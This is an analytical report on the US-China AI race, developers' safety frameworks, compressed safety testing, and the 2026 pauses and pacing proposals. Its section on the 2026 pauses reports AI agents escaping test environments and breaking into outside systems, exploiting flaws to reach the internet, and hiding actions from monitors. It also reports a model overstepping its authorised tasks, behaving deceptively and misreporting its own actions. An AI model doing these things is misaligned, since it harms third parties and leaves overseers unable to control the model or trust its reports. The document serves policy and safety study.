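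Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after *Winning the Race* was released. The American plan may have made China's presentation more pointed without prompting the policy itself. Li was speaking at an annual conference in Shanghai, and his plan built on a governance initiative that Xi had announced in October 2023. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, with Shanghai as its likely home. The contrast with American talk of dominance suited Beijing, and officials could have prepared for it, since Trump had given his staff a public deadline in January.

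Chinese state media reacted mildly to the Super Intelligence Force. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) is a single sentence with no comment. On 16 October, twelve days after Trump's announcement, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that these would restrict exports of the core technology of large models trained on "important data", which regulators define as data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The restriction would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and safety. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both meet the parameter threshold.

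China's proposal would ban some exports outright, including core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents built for national defence, according to Chan (2026) in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreign customers could still query Chinese models through an interface. The rules would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and the government promised automatic licences and other quick procedures for open-source exports.

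These rules are unlikely to be a reply to the Force, because officials could hardly have drafted them in 12 days and the same proposal covers solar panels and biotechnology. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Beijing has used export rules to respond to an American action before, though, when it added algorithms to its export list in 2020 after Trump threatened to ban TikTok. The new rules would resemble American chip controls in method, and they suggest that Beijing now regards its best models as strategic assets. They would not speed up Chinese developers and could slow them by adding paperwork for companies that want foreign customers.

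If American declarations had prompted China to race, Chinese spending on AI should have jumped. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion and would spend about the same in 2026. The Chinese figure leaves out ByteDance, one of the country's largest investors in AI, and Bank of America put the Chinese total at up to $98 billion, which is still far below the American figure. But flat spending does not prove a lack of ambition, since Tencent spent less than it had planned in 2025 because it could not get enough chips.

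### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Several of China's leading AI companies have named AGI as their goal. It is less clear that the Chinese state shares this goal, and there is little public evidence that it is mobilising money and chips to reach AGI before the United States. People who say "China is racing" often cite evidence about the companies to support a claim about the state.

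Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the American story of a two-sided race to superintelligence does not match what is known of Chinese policy. In his view, Beijing has concentrated on useful applications, and American companies benefit from the story when they resist regulation or ask for state support. Luong similarly describes a Chinese strategy of cheap open models and wide adoption, in which factories and robots produce data that improve later models. She leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it lacked chips. If the shortage is the reason, China might race for AGI once it had enough chips.

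Companies and investors can have a commercial motive for invoking the race with China. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on what became *Winning the Race*, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. It argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use data that American ones could not. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites Kevin O'Leary, an investor who faced local opposition to a 9-gigawatt data centre in Utah and said that anyone who wanted China to lead should just stop building data centres. Such motives are a reason to check the claims, but the claims could still be true, since China does have strong developers.

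In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security objected to the term "arms race". He argued that military spending on AI was too small for an arms race in the strict sense, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He still worried that competition could lead militaries to field unsafe systems. AI spending has grown enormously since 2021, but most of it is commercial, so his objection to the term holds up better than his figures.

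Some evidence does suggest that parts of the Chinese state want AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Luong prefers the second sense and points out that Chinese documents use the phrase for broadly capable systems without requiring them to equal human intelligence. The choice of translation can therefore make an industrial policy look like a race for AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with state support, is clearer evidence of interest in AGI because it openly aims at human-like intelligence. But its director, Zhu Songchun, has long doubted that ever-larger language models will achieve this, so the institute is weak evidence that the state is racing along the American path.

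China's compute also limits what it can attempt. In Luong's comparison of two 2025 models, xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ training operations, about 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5 × 10²⁵). The USCC, which had called for an AGI race two years earlier, judged in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of American export controls. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the commission also found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

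Some Americans argue that the United States should prepare for a Chinese AGI programme even if it probably doesn't exist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China's leaders would mount an extraordinary effort once they understood what AGI could do. A government would have good reason to hide such an effort, so its absence from public documents is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Data centres and security measures take years to build, so waiting for proof risks starting too late.

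A small chance that China has a secret programme can justify precautions without justifying a race. Protecting the parameters of American models from theft, monitoring Chinese chip purchases and enforcing export rules are useful whether or not the programme exists. But if the chance is 10%, releasing models sooner with less testing would add danger in the other 90% of cases for no strategic gain, and it might not help in the 10% either.

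Evidence that China wants adoption more than AGI would not reassure everyone in Washington, because some lawmakers fear adoption itself. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that treats open-weight models as a deliberate, state-backed Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The report compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. Its first set of recommendations is to build an American alternative, which makes sense given that American companies already use the Chinese models.

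### How race talk could make itself true

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, distinguished the danger of a real race from the danger of talking as though one were under way. Such talk can make a rival feel threatened and make cooperation seem naive, and it may persuade both sides that they have no time for caution. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that it could help start a real race.

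A simple game shows when this can happen. The payoffs here are invented. Two states each choose to hold back or race, and each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 3, because it wins a more dangerous technology, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival will race, then:

- holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average
- racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p

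Holding back is better for China as long as p, its estimate of the chance that America will race, is below one third. Suppose that Chinese leaders put this chance at 20%. They expect a payoff of 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing, so they hold back. If a series of speeches raises their estimate to 40%, they expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so they race. American officials can then say that they were right all along, although China would have held back without the speeches.

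The result depends on how much each state values winning alone. If that were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and speeches would make no difference. People who think superintelligence would give its owner lasting control over everyone else usually have something like this second game in mind. They may accept everything Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say about rhetoric and still conclude that both sides would race even if neither made any declarations. People who think a hasty winner would probably lose control of the technology value winning alone less, so their view is closer to the first game.

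Declarations about winning can also do harm without speeding up anyone's AI development. After the USCC's call in 2024, an analyst quoted in China Daily (2024), a state-owned newspaper, said that a country that treats everything as a threat has "nowhere to go in terms of cooperation". The newspaper has an interest in that view, but some Americans' arguments fit it. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, and two days later Senator Jim Banks called the contest a "moral race", as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*. An official who believes that falling behind China is the biggest risk will find it hard to support any safety measure that causes delay. Trump has used this reasoning against tighter regulation. Cybernews reports that he said on 29 September 2026 that he did not want to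 govern AI jointly with Xi, although their governments had just agreed to a dialogue.

The best evidence that American talk of a race was self-fulfilling would be Chinese documents or officials citing American declarations as the reason for a new AGI programme. Another sign would be China moving scarce chips from serving customers, which Alibaba's Lin Junyang said in January 2026 took up most of his side's compute, to frontier training. An order to move much of that compute would signal a change in priorities because it would leave less for customers. Showing that the declarations were responsible would also require ruling out other causes. Chinese leaders saw new American models and new chip restrictions in the same months as the speeches, and either could have alarmed them more. In the closest case so far, Beijing reacted to Lutnick's interview by discouraging purchases of an American chip,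 but it did not announce a race to superintelligence.

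## Safety rules and testing times at companies that fear being overtaken

If fear of rivals reduces safety work, the effect should appear in developers' own safety rules and in the time they give testers. Several American developers have included provisions about rivals in their rules, and people involved in testing have described rushed work. These rivals were mostly American. In 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each delayed some work for safety reasons without waiting for competitors to do the same.

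### Rules about careless rivals

Most leading American developers have a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises not to release a High model without adequate safeguards, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

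The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in response to a rival. When OpenAI announced the new version, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text also covers a rival that has developed such a system, even if it has not released it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with evidence to support that claim.

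The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum may be low. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a careless rival at 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. It could also argue that once one dangerous model is widely available, a second adds less risk than the first did. However, if two companies at 80 both followed this clause, neither could lower its safeguards first, so a third company would have to start the decline.

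Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. Under a less noticed passage that may matter as much, OpenAI's internal safety advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and what is publicly known about their safeguards, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Rivals can therefore affect an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the exception or announce anything.

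Google DeepMind included a broader caveat in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, without a list of conditions like OpenAI's. It argued that some precautions do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month had no explicit clause about rivals, but its strictest threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That threshold might not cover a Meta model if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

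None of these provisions mentions China, but a Chinese developer could easily be the first to trigger one, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and their safeguards are therefore easy to remove. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but it did not invoke the exception in its long account of that summer's slowdown.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

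In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise to pause AI development on safety grounds. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

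Under earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic kept its safeguards by default but could lower them if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0 (2026) reverses that default. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

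Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one stopped to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen". In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

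Some commitments to delay survive in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
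| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

For now, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

The appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still listed in version 3.4 from July 2026, contains no promise for a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic is released from the second commitment if even one other developer, American or Chinese, has a comparable model and no convincing safety case. In the models of risky races, a leader is also most tempted to cut its precautions when its lead is narrow and everyone can see it.

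In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway. An outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information important for judging the risk.

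Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *Time* that he worried about danger growing gradually, with no moment that would set off an alarm. A fixed threshold at least creates such a moment. A pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it had been in that position. In Anthropic's defence, rivals would have been unwise to count on the old policy, because the company could always have rewritten it.

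With the new policy, Anthropic is also telling those rivals that it will match their caution if all of them are careful, which gives each a small reason to demonstrate its own precautions. A competitor who pauses alone, however, should not expect Anthropic to follow. Version 3.0 of the policy does not shorten any particular test, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic tested its next models for less time because of it.

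### Days instead of months

The first detailed reports of compressed testing concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* reported in July that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, executives wanted to launch before Google's event, safety staff worked 20-hour days, and a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk because it thought the harms did not fit its definition of severe.

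On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days to assess new models, down from months previously, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months to assess GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Some testers had less than a week to assess o3. The sources blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as competitors.

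OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was balancing speed and thoroughness well. Four days later it published its new framework, which partly explains how the tests had changed. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and orders slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, only when its safety advisers want more evidence. It gives faster releases as a reason to automate, but attributes them to advances in reasoning models rather than to rivals.

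METR reported having much more time than the "days" described by the *Financial Times*, though much less than six months. It had about three weeks to test o3 and o4-mini before OpenAI released them on 16 April, and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. METR warned that longer tests of o3 would probably reveal more. The accounts may differ because testers received access at different times.

Late safety reports are easier to document than short tests. The table counts the days between the first public access to a model and its developer's safety report:

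| Model | First public access | Safety report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. As with deep research, a late report does not prove that the tests were short, but outsiders cannot check the tests until the report appears, and by then people are already using the model.

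The clearest later case of OpenAI reacting to competitors also involved American companies. In December 2025 Sam Altman told staff in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", and OpenAI delayed advertising, shopping agents and other products to improve the chatbot. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* explains that new models from Google and Anthropic had beaten GPT-5 on some benchmarks. *The Verge* reported that OpenAI also brought forward GPT-5.2, which it released on 11 December. The memo is good evidence that rivals affected OpenAI's schedule, but it concerned products and contained no instruction to cut safety tests.

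Among Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 is the most plausible cause of rushed testing at a rival. It may have brought the release of o3-mini forward by some days, but outside researchers had tested o3-mini before R1 appeared. None of the reports of rushed tests names a Chinese model as the cause. We would expect this if developers mostly worry about losing customers and investors to the company with the next-best model, which in 2024 and 2025 was usually in California.

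### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped runs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then restored them one at a time under stricter controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, after early tests, it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in. It slowed the model's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

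The framework called for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI partially halted development, continuing Astra workloads that met the new security controls while a significant number of others stayed paused.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described the wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Before resuming work, it strengthened the barriers around its research systems and extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now check a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If the detectors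 find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, a developer would get about a sixth less of the monitored work done. A company that cared only about speed would not choose to do this monitoring, though one that had just broken into another company's systems also had legal and commercial reasons to do it.

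OpenAI's caution was too brief to take it out of the race. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. Two days later, and 27 days after its first public warning, it began releasing the model to selected businesses. OpenAI claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

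The next pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

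The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

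Product launches continued during this pause in training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. It had already finished training these models, so the pause did not delay them. Any delay would affect later models, which would arrive a week or two late.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was a better test, because the model was finished and due to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to overstep its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI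 shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and misreported its own actions in some tests.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than they would have if the shelved model had launched in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, which may be a coincidence but is consistent with OpenAI still watching its American rival closely.

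In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, which gave it reason to slow down. At the end of August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he gave outsiders little information to judge the delay. He mentioned it while suggesting that the industry did not need the joint slowdown that other executives had begun to propose.

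It is hard to find a rival that clearly gained from any of this. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind the release pace of its rivals and of open-weight developers, but OpenAI regained at least a claim to the lead in early September and again in November. Chinese developers would have needed much longer pauses to catch up. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, about a fifth of the four months that is the shortest recent estimate of the Chinese lag.

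OpenAI and Anthropic paused in response to accidents and test results rather than rivals. Competition therefore did not prevent these companies from slowing down when their own models alarmed them, though it may have shortened the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, but did not say by how much.

### Safety tests in China

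Chinese developers face a test before release that American ones do not. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the service. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 questions drawn from the bank must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

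Officials also test models themselves. An employee of one Chinese AI company told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company had failed the first time and that the process took months. An American announcement cannot shorten the process, because the regulator decides when the company has passed. Most of the 31 risks in the standard concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and breaches of privacy, rather than whether a model could help make a weapon or escape human control. The rules cover services to the public in China, so they do not clearly apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights.

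The developers' publications reflect similar priorities. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) includes a section on attempts to provoke harmful answers, and Z.ai reported GLM-4.5's score on a Chinese safety benchmark the same year. Alibaba has released open models that filter dangerous prompts and answers. DeepSeek added a safety assessment to its R1 paper eight months after releasing the model. These documents contain little about weapons or loss of control, and none gives the number of days spent on testing.

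Z.ai promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, but missed that deadline. In December 2024 a Chinese industry association published safety commitments that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed, including one to test their models by attacking them. Like the American frameworks, these commitments are voluntary.

Outside assessments mostly find weaker safeguards in Chinese models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but R1-0528 is public, so others can repeat the tests. Earlier that year, Cisco researchers found that R1 blocked none of 50 harmful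 prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96% of the same prompts, so weak safeguards are not unique to China.

The Future of Life Institute graded three Chinese companies in its December 2025 safety index and gave none of them more than a D, roughly the same as xAI and Meta and well below Anthropic and OpenAI. The index rewards published policies, so it favours companies that write theirs in the American style. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested Chinese and American models for severe risks in 2025 and concluded that none had crossed its red lines, though some had reached a level that calls for stronger precautions.

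None of this shows that Chinese developers test less because they fear American rivals. A small company short of chips may neglect safety tests because it needs the staff and computing power for other work. Domestic competition could have the same effect, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release models within weeks of one another. A developer that publishes its models' weights also has less reason to invest in safeguards, because users can remove them.

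### Separating competition from other causes

Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested o3 without competition from Google or xAI. GPT-4 is a poor baseline because it was a large change from earlier models, while many later releases were smaller changes to models that testers already knew. The drop in testing time from six months to a few weeks could therefore reflect testers' experience as well as fear of rivals. The reports about GPT-4o are stronger evidence of that fear because they connect a particular week of testing with a particular rival's event.

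Most of the information also comes from people with something to gain. Companies have good reason to publicise a pause and none to publicise a hurried test, so the public record of 2026 may make them look more cautious than they were. The employees who spoke to newspapers were anonymous, and those who thought the tests were adequate had less reason to call a journalist. METR can report when it got access to a model, but not what OpenAI's own staff did before then.

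A shorter testing period can still include more testing, because an automated system can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, which a team of experts could not do in a month. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent tests. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to write a question about, like the GPT-4 abilities that took two months to find.

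OpenAI's newest precautions apply while a model is still in training, so testing time doesn't include them. A developer could now spend more on safety than it did in 2023 and still release a model two weeks after finishing it. Outsiders could judge such cases better if developers published three dates for every model: when they finished the released version, when outside testers got access to it, and when the public did.

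## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the objection about China

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work without waiting for rivals. That summer many of their employees, and then their chief executives, also called for slowing frontier AI development as a whole, which they thought no company could do alone. Critics replied that China would carry on and take the lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who made the best-known proposal, accepted much of that objection and built his plan around it.

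### The open letter of July 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pacing means developing AI more slowly than one could, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

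A day later, the newsletter writer thezvi counted 1,224 names in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but xAI was notably absent. By one count using staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Support was therefore much stronger among senior researchers than among these companies' staff as a whole.

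The letter does not mention China, saying only that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Some signatories were more direct. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted American companies to disclose more about their training first, but argued that transparency at home would not solve an international race.

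Fortune (2026) suggests that the cautious wording may reflect Washington's recent actions. Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities. The government had thus already held back American models on security grounds while saying that the country had to stay ahead.

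### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because it increasingly helped build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

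He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
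2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors that agree to limit their output can break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei set out four levels of agreement with China, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on the American-Soviet missile limits of the 1970s. The highest is a full pause.

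Until there is such an agreement, Amodei thinks any American slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his reasoning. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, he thinks, Chinese projects would overtake them, run the risks the Americans were trying to prevent, and perhaps dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. He therefore also wants to end sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers, and tighten security at American companies.

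Within two days, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." None of them named a rate of progress they would accept, so most of this support didn't bind their companies to anything. The exception was the essay's first step, which Anthropic committed to on its own and OpenAI promised to match.

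Anthropic has since started working with embedded evaluators, who will see far more than outsiders could before. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes them sound more independent than they are, because bank supervisors work for the state, whereas Anthropic invited these evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, also pointed out that METR, the group Amodei named as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

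Anthropic had commercial reasons to favour pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The leading company loses less from a slowdown if all the companies keep their positions. Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. That is true if their only serious competitors are each other, but each still needs to know that the other will slow down too.

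### The objection and who holds it

The claim that America cannot risk slowing down is older than the letter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it partly to technology executives. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War."

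In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, though neither the letter nor the essay had proposed one. Trump said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China led in AI. He wanted developers to be accountable for what they built but thought it important to stay ahead.

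Amodei himself told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. Put together, these arguments make a serious case:

- China would keep going at its present speed.
- The American lead is only a few months, so any slowdown long enough to help with safety would use it up.
- A Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a fast American one.
- A joint slowdown would avoid this, but nobody could check whether China was keeping to it.

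### How much time the lead would buy

Most measurements from 2026 put the American lead at four to eight months. Suppose it is seven months and China keeps its present speed. If American developers work at half speed, China catches up after 14 months. By then the Americans have made seven months' progress, so they are seven months behind where they would have been. If they work at three-quarters speed, China needs 28 months to catch up, but the delay is again seven months. The Americans therefore cannot delay a dangerous capability by more than their lead without being overtaken, however they spread out the slowdown.

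On these figures, Amodei's own plan would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for. He would limit the slowdown to the length of the US lead, which would allow about six months. A full year would require a longer US lead or a slowdown in China as well.

The US lead may be somewhat longer than Epoch AI's average of seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, points out that the average compares public release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds its own estimate of two months to the lead, and the resulting nine months still gives Amodei less than a year.

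### Whether China would keep its speed

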